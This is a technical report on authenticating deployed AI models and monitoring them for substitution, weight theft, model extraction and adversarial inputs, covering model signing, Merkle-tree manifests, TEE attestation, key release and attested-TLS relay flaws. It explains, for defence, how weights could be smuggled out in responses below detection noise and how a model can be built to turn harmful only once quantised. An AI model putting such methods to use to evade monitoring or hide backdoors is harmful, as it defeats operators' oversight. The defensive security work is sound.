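# Authenticating deployed AI models and monitoring them for tampering, copying and adversarial inputs

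## What a running model must be protected against

A deployed AI model is a trained model that runs as a service and answers requests from people or other programs. Authenticating it means checking that the model giving the answers is the one its operator approved. Monitoring it means watching the service for signs that someone is altering the model, stealing it, copying it or feeding it inputs built to make it misbehave. Both use many methods from ordinary computer security, where checking the identity of a web server or the integrity of a file is routine. Models add three difficulties. A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of learned numbers that no reviewer can check by eye. A substitute model can give plausible answers. Anyone allowed to ask questions also learns a little about the model from every reply.

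### The path of one request

Suppose a policyholder types a question into an insurance company's chat assistant, which runs on a hosted language model. The insurer's software sends the question over the network with an API key, a secret string that identifies the insurer's account. A gateway checks the key, applies usage limits and passes the request on. NVIDIA's reference architecture for inference providers (companies that run trained models on customers' inputs) places authentication, policy and routing at this stage. Gateways also tend to keep logs, which may hold the policyholder's question in plain text.

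The inference server then wraps the question in a prompt template, fixed text that marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's words begin. A tokenizer splits the result into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes. NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* describes how both steps run in a frontend component of its serving framework, Dynamo, before anything reaches the GPU workers. vLLM, an open-source inference server, divides the work similarly. One process handles web traffic and input, another schedules the work and manages the cache, and one worker per GPU runs the model, so a typical four-GPU machine runs six processes.

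The memory of those GPUs holds the weights and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one task or customer. At each step, the GPUs score every possible next token, and the sampling settings (a "temperature", a random seed) control which one the server picks. The server repeats this until the answer is complete, then turns the tokens back into text and returns it through the gateway. The server originally loaded the weights from storage. The stored copy should be encrypted, in which case the decryption key is as valuable as the weights.

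Much of what shapes an answer is therefore outside the weights. Someone who edits the prompt template can insert an instruction into every conversation without changing the weights, and a wrong tokenizer garbles the model's input. For this reason, NVIDIA's architecture keeps the tokenizer alongside the model revision in its validation catalogue, and *SecureInfer* (2025), a design for protecting models on phones and other local devices, lists adapters among the assets to defend.

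### Five threats and who can carry them out

Substitution means that a model other than the approved one answers. It is easiest before loading, while the model is still a file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) names three possible attackers: a malicious maintainer, someone using a compromised publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download between a mirror and the user. Each needs write access to the file but doesn't need to see any queries afterwards.

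Whoever controls the routing can also substitute a model later. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) assumes an attacker who can redirect traffic, cause network failures and start extra copies of approved software. A genuine copy passes any check that verifies only which software is running, even if the attacker chose where to run it, so a useful identity has to specify the deployment as well as the model. The provider might also substitute a smaller model, because it costs less to run and the customer sees only text.

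An attacker can also change a model's weights in memory after the server has loaded the correct file. This normally requires administrator rights on the machine, which the cloud host has and a well-placed insider may have. However, some hardware attacks let another tenant of the same machine flip bits in memory without those rights.

An attacker may also attempt weight exfiltration, the removal of the weights themselves. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already compromised the model server and can read unencrypted weights. The attacker must still move them off the server, which is difficult because of their size. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) put frontier models at terabytes of storage, far more than a thief of customer records has to move. One method is to open fake accounts and collect responses from the server that carry pieces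 of the weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, study this method as a form of steganography, the hiding of data inside innocent-looking messages. It could be used by an outsider who has broken in, an insider or the host.

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model, records the answers and trains a copy on them, all without breaking in. According to RAND's *Model Extraction*, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs from a service without rate limits, enough to train an imitation at a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty low to moderate and the consequences high. The attacker is a customer, or an outsider with enough accounts to pass for many customers. The attacker can also use the copy to search privately for inputs that will fool the original.

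Adversarial inputs require the least access of all, since the attacker only has to get the model to process some text, an image or sound. A customer can submit it directly, and an outsider without an account can plant it in a web page or document that the model later reads on someone else's behalf. RAND's 2024 report includes prompts that trigger code execution among its 38 routes to stealing a model's weights.

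In both extraction and adversarial-input attacks, the approved model gives a genuine answer from approved hardware. Proof of identity, however strong, will not reveal either attack, so the operator has to monitor the traffic.

Who counts as an attacker also depends on which party is being protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) separates the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, and treats each as a threat to the other two's secrets. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential containers makes finer distinctions. The platform operator must never see weights, keys or decrypted memory, but everyone still relies on it to keep the service running, because it can always delete the workload or cut the network.

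### The vocabulary of proof and detection

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing one bit in a terabyte of weights produces a completely different SHA-256 hash, which is 64 hexadecimal characters long. But a hash only shows that two files match, and an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published hash too.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer makes signatures with a private key, and everyone else holds a public key that can only check them. For instance, a release team signs the hash of the approved weights, and a server refuses any file whose hash lacks that signature. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, so others can tell whose key it is. A browser relies on one to decide that it has reached the real bank. An attacker could still record a valid reply and send it again later,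 so protocols use a nonce, a random number good for one exchange. The verifier sends a new nonce with each challenge and rejects any reply without it.

None of this protects a model from the machine it runs on. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of hardware whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot normally read or change, is designed to do so. A cloud administrator who dumps the memory of a server with a working TEE gets the weights only in encrypted form. GPUs are physically separate from the main processor, so the protected area has to extend to them; NVIDIA's H100 has built-in support for this. In mid-2024, RAND judged the approach promising but not ready for production. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates the first general release of its confidential-container design to May 2026.

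A measurement is a hash of the software or settings that a machine has loaded, which a verifier compares with an approved value. If one library in the serving software changes, the measurement no longer matches. Remote attestation sends these measurements to another party in a statement signed by the hardware. For example, a key service might withhold the decryption key for the weights until it has checked that statement. Attestation identifies what the machine loaded but does not show whether it is sound, so a program with a security hole can still pass if its measurement matches the approved value.

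A detector estimates how likely an attack is, so it can be wrong. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. At a rate of 1 per cent, a service with a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, gets about 10,000 false alarms daily. Even if the detector catches every attack, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. False alarms often have mundane causes. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that rerunning the same prompt on a trusted server can give different tokens through numerical noise alone, and that a thief who works slowly can escape notice because of that noise.

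AUC, the area under the curve that plots detected attacks against false positives, summarises a detector's quality in one number. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while a detector with an AUC of 0.95 ranks 95 per cent of such pairs correctly. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when its false-positive rate must be very low. If the scores of attacks and of harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches half the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but only about 22 per cent of them at 0.1 per cent, which is the more realistic setting for a busy service.

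### What "identity-bound inference" means

There is no standard name for serving a model in a way that proves which model produced an answer. *KNOX* (2026) calls this "inference binding". Its system hashes the weights once per run and each input-output pair as it occurs, inside a TEE that spans processor and GPU. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses "proof of inference" for a signature that covers the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output together. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses "verifiable inference on a committed model", in which the operator fixes a digest of the model in advance and proves its answers against that digest, under a condition that limits how often a different model could pass.

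"Identity-bound inference" is a looser term for the same family of techniques, though not an established one. This report uses it for any method of serving a model that cryptographically ties requests and answers to a named model and a named deployment.

Glukhov, in *Position*, argues that a model's identity is a convention, not a property. Finite tests cannot establish that two models always behave alike, and structurally different networks can compute the same function. Glukhov would still treat models as stable objects, but wants people to state which equivalence they are assuming. For example, a compressed copy of a model may answer almost identically but have an entirely different hash. An operator who defines identity by hash treats the copy as a different model, which is a sensible security rule as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the two behave differently.

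### How strong an attacker to plan for

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five grades of capacity and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the grade each should withstand. The figures for people, time and money below come from RAND's original chart, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

| Level | RAND's definition: a system that... | Attacker, at the upper end |
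|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" of moderate effort or without a specific target | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
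| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, state-level infrastructure |

Under these definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can likely defend against the attackers specified for its level, while an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. RAND's shorter summary omits this qualification and describes an SL5 system simply as protected. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable for the time being. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

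RAND's security levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND left the integrity of the model and the misuse of legitimate access out of scope, so a customer can't infer from an SL4 rating whether the operator would notice a swapped model or a malicious prompt. The levels also don't cover a provider that cheats its own customers, since it needs neither a budget nor a break-in to do so. RAND's practice of identifying the attacker before choosing the defence does apply to the other threats. For example, its threat model includes insiders only from SL3 upward.

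### Controls and their blind spots

| Threat | Main control | What the control cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution of the model | Signed list of approved files; remote attestation before the service starts; signed answers | A harmful model that the approver signed; a malicious software image from the model provider itself |
| Change in memory | TEE; repeated checks of the weights while the model runs | Physical attacks and side channels; flaws in the code inside the TEE; changes that come and go between checks |
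| Weight exfiltration | Encrypted weights with controlled key release; limits on outgoing data; reruns of sampled answers on a trusted server | Leaks small enough to pass for numerical noise; theft from a forgotten backup |
| Model extraction | Query limits; monitoring of accounts for copying patterns | Queries spread thinly over many accounts; a paying customer whose purpose looks ordinary |
| Adversarial inputs | Detectors on inputs and outputs | Attacks unlike those used to build the detector; harmful requests split into harmless-looking parts |

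## Recording exactly which model has been approved

An operator needs a record of the approved model to recognise a substitute. This record, the model manifest, is a signed list of the hashes of all the model's files. Before writing it, the operator has to decide which changes would make the model a different one.

### What belongs in the manifest

Hashing the weights alone is not enough, since the tokenizer, prompt template and adapters also shape the answers. The configuration file does too, because it determines how the server assembles the weights into a network. Answers can also depend on numerical precision, the number of bits the hardware uses for each number. Rounding to 8 bits instead of 16 slightly shifts the scores of the candidate tokens, which can change the chosen token and everything after it when two candidates have close scores.

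*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation that treats weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit. It doesn't mention prompt templates, adapters or precision, but the format can list any file. An operator can therefore put the template and adapters in the model's folder, along with a short text file that gives the precision, serving software and default sampling settings. The launch script has to read its settings from that file, because signing the file doesn't make the server use them.

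A model's name is not enough to identify exactly which model has been approved. The name "Llama 3.1 70B", for example, omits details that appear in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. The container in that example offers a profile called "vllm-bf16-tp1-pp1", which specifies the serving engine, a 16-bit number format and how many GPUs share the work. The files come from a catalogue version tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix".

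CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing one manifest for the whole collection of files, partly because files signed separately can become mismatched. A server could combine last month's tokenizer with this month's weights, and both signatures would still be valid. If the prompt changes weekly and the weights twice a year, the operator can keep separate manifests for the base model and the deployment, and include the hash of the base model's manifest in the deployment's. A new prompt then needs a new approval, but the operator doesn't have to hash the weights again.

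The model-signing tool leaves Git-related paths out of the manifest by default, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), so nothing the server loads should be stored there. If the operator encrypts the stored copy, the manifest should list hashes of the decrypted files, because re-encrypting a file under a new key changes the encrypted version's hash.

### Hashing a terabyte

The simplest method is to hash the whole model with SHA-256 and record the result. CoSAI considers this adequate for small models. It recommends a separate hash for each file of a larger model, and for each portion of a file in the very largest models.

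A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The publisher hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single value remains, the root hash. Changing any file changes that file's hash and every hash above it, including the root.

A 1 TB model stored as 200 files of 5 GB has 200 file hashes, which take up 6,400 bytes. Combining them takes 199 further hash operations on about 64 bytes each, which is negligible work. If someone alters file 137, a verifier who hashes all 200 files will get the wrong root. The two values just below the root cover files 1–128 and files 129–200. Only the first matches the approved tree, so the altered file is in the second group. The verifier follows the mismatch down through files 129–192, 129–160, 129–144, 137–144, 137–140 and 137–138, and reaches file 137 at the eighth step.

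The table assumes that one processor hashes 1 GB per second.

| Task | One hash for the whole model | 200 file hashes in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Check a copy that may have changed | Read 1 TB, about 17 minutes | Read 1 TB, but many processors can share the work |
| Find the changed file | Not possible from the hash | Eight steps down the tree |
| Approve a new version of one file | Rehash 1 TB | Rehash 5 GB, about 5 seconds, and eight small hashes above it |
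| Prove that one file belongs to the model | Supply the whole model | Supply the file and eight hashes (256 bytes) |

Only a publisher who knows that the other 199 files are unchanged can get the saving in the third row. A verifier looking for tampering can't assume that, so they have to read the full terabyte.

With only 200 files, the tree isn't necessary, because a verifier who holds the signed list can check each file against it. The OMS format uses such a list. The tree is more useful when there are many thousands of pieces, or when a checker stores only the root, as a service that releases decryption keys might.

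Smaller pieces locate a change more precisely. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing* tool can hash only whole files or "shards", which are portions of files. Sigstore notes that hashing shards in parallel is much faster for large files but makes the signed record longer. Shards of 100 MB would give the example model 10,000 hashes, totalling 320 kB.

Another option is to hash each layer's weights separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, as Sharif (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. It has one author, is dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October 2026, so it is a source of ideas and not a standard. Layer hashes would show an engineer which part of the network had changed, and they would stay the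 same if the weights were repackaged into different files. However, they cover nothing else in a file, including any code that runs when it is loaded. The draft also requires a "canonical order" for the weights without defining it, so two correct programs could compute different root hashes for the same model. Its record for weights has no field for a tokenizer, prompt template or adapter. An operator who adopted the draft would still need file hashes.

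### Who signs, and with which key

The signature covers only the manifest, so signing takes almost no time once the hashing is done. Protecting the key is the hard part. Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can approve any model in its owner's name until someone notices the theft.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. A developer or an automated training job signs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that proof of the log entry accompanies the model, so a consumer can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

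To verify a model, the consumer gives the tool the model folder, the signature file and the identity that should have signed. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed list. The expected identity can be as narrow as one workflow file on the main branch of one GitHub repository. Consumers should choose this identity carefully, because an attacker can also get a valid certificate, though only in the attacker's own name.

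Stolen accounts are a weak point because Sigstore's *Security Model* for its certificate authority treats a valid sign-in token as sufficient proof that someone owns an email address. Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves it to the identity provider to deal with compromised accounts and recommends two-factor sign-in. The log makes misuse visible, including an insider's attempt to sign an unapproved model for the company, but someone there has to watch for entries in the company's name. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a rotating group of five keyholders from different companies and universities controls Sigstore's root of trust. That root can revoke Sigstore's own services if an attacker takes one over.

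The certificate authority doesn't revoke individual certificates because they expire so soon. Their short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key but doesn't help an operator withdraw a model. If researchers find a serious flaw in a model a year after its approval, its old signature still verifies, and an attacker could quietly put the flawed version back into service. The operator needs its own current list of accepted root hashes, and servers must check this list as well as the signature.

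NVIDIA uses the same format with a conventional key. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to its security documentation, however, signing has begun and complete coverage is an eventual goal. A customer can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for the "Signed" badge in the catalogue.

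NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. Its signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta produced them. CoSAI recommends also signing models at the end of training, because an insider could alter them between training and release.

A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the verification command. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool itself, since a fake tool could report any model as valid. The customer should keep a trusted copy of the certificate instead of fetching a new one from NVIDIA's catalogue service each time, because an attacker who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer checks a fresh download in a separate folder, but the container fetches its own copy and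 checks it only against built-in checksums. The customer should therefore make the container load the copy that passed the signature check.

Neither of NVIDIA's guides explains how the company would rotate or revoke its signing key. Sharif's draft goes further, with three tiers of keys:

- A provider root key lasts for years, stays inside a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key) and signs the keys below it.
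- Model signing keys last for months, one per family of models, and sign the records for weights and deployments.
- Inference signing keys last for days or weeks, one per running deployment, and sign individual answers.

Sharif recommends replacing inference keys at least monthly. An attacker who steals one can then compromise a single deployment for a few weeks at most, whereas an attacker who steals the root key can forge everything. To replace an inference key, the provider publishes the new key before using it and leaves the old one on the public list for 30 days so that customers can still check recent answers. If an attacker steals an inference key, the provider removes it from the list at once and publishes a signed notice.

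The draft gives no such procedure for a stolen model signing key, although that theft would do more damage. One workable response could begin with a notice, signed with the root key, that names the stolen key and the time of the theft. The operator then uses a new key to sign every manifest it still approves, which requires no rehashing if the original hash records are intact. An independent timestamp or log entry for each old signature helps separate genuine approvals from forgeries made after the theft.

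A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures in Sharif's draft. In a statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

### Linking a quantised copy to its original

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 1 TB example to roughly 250 GB. This changes every weight file, so no hash in the original manifest matches the quantised copy. CoSAI requires a new signature for every derived model, including quantised ones. That signature identifies the copy, but a further signed record has to show which original it came from.

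Sharif's quantisation record contains the hash and signature of the original model, the hash of the quantised copy, the quantisation method, and the name and hash of the program used. For each layer, it also lists the hashes before and after quantisation and two measures of error, the largest change to any single weight and the mean of the squared changes. A verifier rejects a copy if these errors exceed the limit for the method. The draft leaves implementers to set the limits.

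A verifier can use these numbers to detect a damaged layer, a crude modification, a copy made from the wrong original or a careless record. The draft's own example lists a layer with a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. These values can't both be true, because the mean of the squared errors can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144 here. A verifier should run this check first.

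Error bounds are much weaker against an attacker who prepares the original. Suppose quantisation rounds weights to steps of 0.01. A weight of 0.0149 becomes 0.01, while one of 0.0151 becomes 0.02. The rounding error is 0.0049 in both cases, but the quantised weights differ by a full step. By nudging billions of weights across such boundaries, an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once it has been quantised correctly. Sharif lists this attack among the draft's threats and puts its success rate at 88.7 per cent, but does not name the research behind the figure. Because every layer's error looks normal, the error limits would not stop the attack, and the operator has to run its safety tests on the quantised copy.

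A consumer who receives only the copy can't recompute the errors and has to trust whoever signed them. Someone who also has the original can do a stricter test by running the recorded program again and comparing hashes. If the process is repeatable, this catches any change made after quantisation, however small. The draft's record may not contain enough information for this, because some methods it covers, such as GPTQ and AWQ, tune the rounding on sample text, and the record has no field for that text.

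### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who approved a set of files and that the files haven't changed since. If the approver trained the model on poisoned data that gave it a backdoor, the signature is still valid. CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee that a model performs well or is robust. A signer can attach test scores to the manifest, but the signature shows only who reported the scores, not whether they are accurate.

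Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a security checkpoint that admits, quarantines or blocks a model before it enters a trusted environment. It checks signatures, scans for malicious code and refuses file formats that can run code on loading. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and uses such a format. The checkpoint quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can then supply the evidence or convert the files to a safe format. Tan and colleagues accept that scanning can miss a subtle backdoor, and they have not yet measured how many attacks their design would stop or how many harmless models it would hold up. Quarantine is still a sensible default, because the alternative is to admit models despite missing evidence.

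CoSAI advises checking a model right after download and again just before loading it from disk. Even then, an attacker with write access could replace a file that has already passed while the rest are being checked, because a full check of the example model takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second. Read-only storage largely prevents this, as does hashing the data while the server copies it into memory. Once the weights are in memory, an attacker can alter them without touching the files, so the signature on disk will still verify.

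## Letting only the approved model start and obtain a credential

A signed manifest alone doesn't stop a server from running another model. To enforce the approval, an operator can encrypt the stored weights and give the decryption key only to a machine that proves, through remote attestation, that it has loaded the approved software. The service can use the same proof to obtain a short-lived credential that other systems accept.

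### From encrypted weights to an open service

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its 2026 reference architecture, has twelve steps, four of which come before any service starts. The model provider builds and signs the workload image, the packaged software that will serve the model. It then encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing their key. Next, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register reference values, the approved measurements of the guest system, runtime policy, workload image and GPU state. Finally, the platform operator prepares the machines and their firmware.

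In the third step, the platform operator helps supply the reference values used to judge its own machines. In NVIDIA's threat model, a separate key-release authority therefore owns those values, and by default it doesn't administer the machines.

Next, Kubernetes, the software that assigns containers to machines, picks an eligible machine. A runtime called Kata starts the service inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual machine that runs as a TEE. The platform measures what it loads. Software inside the virtual machine requests the model key from a key broker. It first obtains a fresh nonce from the verifier to rule out replayed evidence, then produces evidence about the CPU, GPU, guest system, workload and policy.

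The key broker checks the evidence against the reference values, the hardware vendors' certificates and the release policy. If everything matches, it sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The service can then decrypt the weights in protected memory, and it accepts traffic only after doing so.

The weights also have to reach the GPU without being exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for GPUs with built-in protection, in which the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them to it. This design doesn't cover the links between GPUs, so an operator whose model spans several GPUs has to secure those links separately. An alternative is to attach an unprotected accelerator to the CPU's TEE, but data then travels between the two unencrypted, which exposes it to some side-channel attacks.

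### A refusal: GPU firmware that nobody approved

Suppose a technician updates the GPU firmware on one machine and nobody registers the new version. Kubernetes then places the model service on that machine, and the verifier checks the evidence.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence contain the current nonce? | Pass |
| Do the signatures come from genuine CPU and GPU hardware? | Pass |
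| Do the guest system, workload image and runtime policy match? | Pass |
| Is confidential mode on and debugging off? | Pass |
| Does the GPU firmware match an approved value? | **Fail** |

The broker withholds the key. The container may still be running, but it holds only encrypted weights and never opens for traffic.

An unapproved firmware update might still be sound. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a hosted model service, describes two checks that help to tell such an update from a forgery. On AMD machines, a proxy on the customer's side uses NVIDIA's attestation service to compare the GPU's measurements with values that NVIDIA has signed. The proxy then applies the approved policy to the result. Firmware that NVIDIA never released fails the first check, and a genuine release that the policy excludes fails the second. The proxy refuses the connection in either case.

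An operator who responds to such an outage by accepting any genuine firmware would also accept versions with known security holes. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in some Xeon 6 processors that use TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines, and released microcode updates. Under a policy with no minimum version, unpatched machines would keep receiving model keys. It is safer to register the new value before the update, accept both versions while the update rolls out, and then delete the old value.

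### Tying the weights to the evidence

So far, the evidence identifies the software but not the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that can serve many models and rarely changes, so its measurement is the same whichever model it loads. Encryption only partly solves this. The key for one model won't decrypt another model's files, but it will decrypt an older, flawed version that the operator encrypted under the same key. If the loader also accepts unencrypted files, encryption doesn't limit which models it can run.

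In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) hard-code the expected model revision and file digests in the attested container image. At start-up, a loader checks the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration against those digests before vLLM can load them. Substituting a model requires changing the digests, which changes the image and therefore the attestation evidence. Code in the image also verifies the GPU before vLLM starts, so users don't have to examine GPU evidence, but they do have to trust that code.

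The drawback is that every new model version needs a new image and new reference values. The evidence in this system also covers the container's startup command, so an operator could put the hash of the model manifest in that command and leave the image unchanged. Prompt templates and adapters need the same treatment if the server loads them from separate files.

Another option is to store the model on a read-only disk that Linux verifies using a Merkle tree over its blocks, with the root hash included in the measured boot settings. The kernel checks each block as it reads it, so the server doesn't need to check the whole model before loading it. For a 1 TB model in 4 KB blocks, the tree holds about 244 million block hashes and takes up just under 8 GB.

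### Where to keep the decryption key

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a key management system (KMS) holds the model key. The service generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation document. The KMS checks the document and encrypts the model key with that public key, so an eavesdropper who copies the reply can't decrypt it.

The easiest choice is the cloud provider's KMS, which may already support rules based on attestation. But an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the KMS policy to allow themselves to decrypt, and bypass the TEE.

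A KMS on the model owner's own machine removes that risk. But the owner then has to build it securely, including the code that validates attestation documents, and protect its connection to the outside network.

The owner can also run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5. Restarts are a problem because some TEEs have no persistent storage, so the KMS may have to run permanently and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

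Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline until a service needs to load the weights. This has little effect on normal operation, since a server needs the key only when it starts.

### Giving the verified service a credential

Once the service is running, it has to identify itself to other systems, such as the gateway or a customer database. In an ordinary cloud deployment, an administrator attaches a role to a machine or service account, and programs running on that machine or under that account can obtain the role's credentials. If someone replaces the container with one that serves a different model, the new container can still obtain the credentials, because access depends only on where the program runs.

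SPIFFE is an open specification for giving programs their own identities, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, describes how SPIRE issues a credential in two stages:

1. A SPIRE agent on the host proves the host's identity to a central server. It can use a secret set at deployment, a document from the cloud provider or a trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys and measurements.
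2. The program asks the agent for a credential. The agent asks the operating system, Kubernetes or the container runtime what the program is. If the answer matches a registered rule, the program gets a credential signed by the server.

The credential, called an SVID, can be a certificate or a token, and SPIRE manages its renewal. Certificates are safer because a thief also needs the matching private key, whereas anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires.

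Whether an SVID is any better than a cloud role depends on the registered rule. A rule that checks only the Kubernetes service account has the same weakness as a cloud role, because a substitute container running under that account also qualifies. The rule should therefore include the container image's digest. If the image contains the model's file digests, as in Shiina and colleagues' system, the SVID is a credential for a particular model.

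Another weakness of SPIRE is that its agent relies on what the host's operating system and container runtime report, and the platform operator controls both. Segat describes SPIRE's attestation as local by construction and points to attempts to extend it. One experimental plugin issues identities only on hosts that pass a remote integrity check. Two unadopted Internet-Drafts would connect hardware evidence to workload credentials.

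In the meantime, an operator can combine the existing parts by running the SPIRE agent inside the confidential virtual machine and having the key broker release the agent's deployment secret along with the model key. An agent on an unapproved machine never gets the secret, so it can't obtain credentials. The service should request its SVID only after the loader has checked the model files.

If the SVID lasts an hour and the operator requires a new attestation before each renewal, a machine that fails its next attestation loses its identity within an hour. Some cloud providers let a program exchange a credential from its own issuer for a cloud access token, so the program doesn't need to store long-lived cloud keys. The administrator has to register each outside issuer by hand. SPIFFE handles only authentication, so a separate policy has to define what the service may do.

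### Binding the evidence to the connection

Valid evidence shows that an approved machine exists somewhere, but a client also needs to know that its own connection ends inside that machine. Suppose an attacker sits between the insurer's gateway and the model service. The gateway sends a nonce, which the attacker forwards to the genuine service. The service replies with fresh, correctly signed evidence, and the attacker passes it back. If the evidence isn't tied to the connection, the gateway accepts it and sends the policyholder's question to the attacker, who can read it and answer with any model. The same kind of relay against a badly designed key service would give the attacker the model key.

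The usual defence is to generate a key pair inside the TEE and include the public key, or its hash, in the signed evidence. Cohere does this with the key that encrypts customers' requests. An attacker can still relay the evidence but can't decrypt what the client sends unless the private key leaks.

Attested TLS applies this idea to TLS, the protocol that secures HTTPS connections, but it has proved hard to get right. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client checks what the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. One compromised TEE anywhere could therefore endanger every such connection. According to the IETF Internet-Draft *RATS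 Security Considerations* (2026), such an attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine. Clients should therefore check an ordinary certificate for the server as well as the evidence.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that analyses formal models of protocols, to look for relay attacks. They tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The bindings used the client's random value, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, an early value derived from the handshake, and combinations of these. None of the seven bound the evidence to the keys that protect application data.

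In TLS 1.3, the server sends its evidence before its last handshake message. The keys that protect application data depend on a record of the handshake that includes that last message, so the evidence can be tied at most to earlier keys.

The binding determines how easy the attack is. If the evidence contains only the client's random value, the attacker only has to forward that value to a genuine machine. Sardar and colleagues found this design in an AI system from Meta. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* notes that an extensive review by the security firm Trail of Bits had missed the flaw.

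If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker has to steal the private key first. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for an affected product called Cocos AI, lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit the processor's speculative work) as ways to do that. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that weak random numbers or careless provisioning of keys could also expose it. As long as the private key stays secret, an outsider who controls only the network can't relay a connection to such a server, but a single leaked key lets a thief impersonate the attested service.

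Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues urge developers to finish the handshake first and then request evidence tied to the completed session. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, moved two of its libraries to this approach in September 2026. In the researchers' analysis that month, products from Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable. The researchers are also promoting their own protocol for attestation after the handshake, which avoids the known timing problem. Its formal analysis is still under way, so builders shouldn't treat it as proven.

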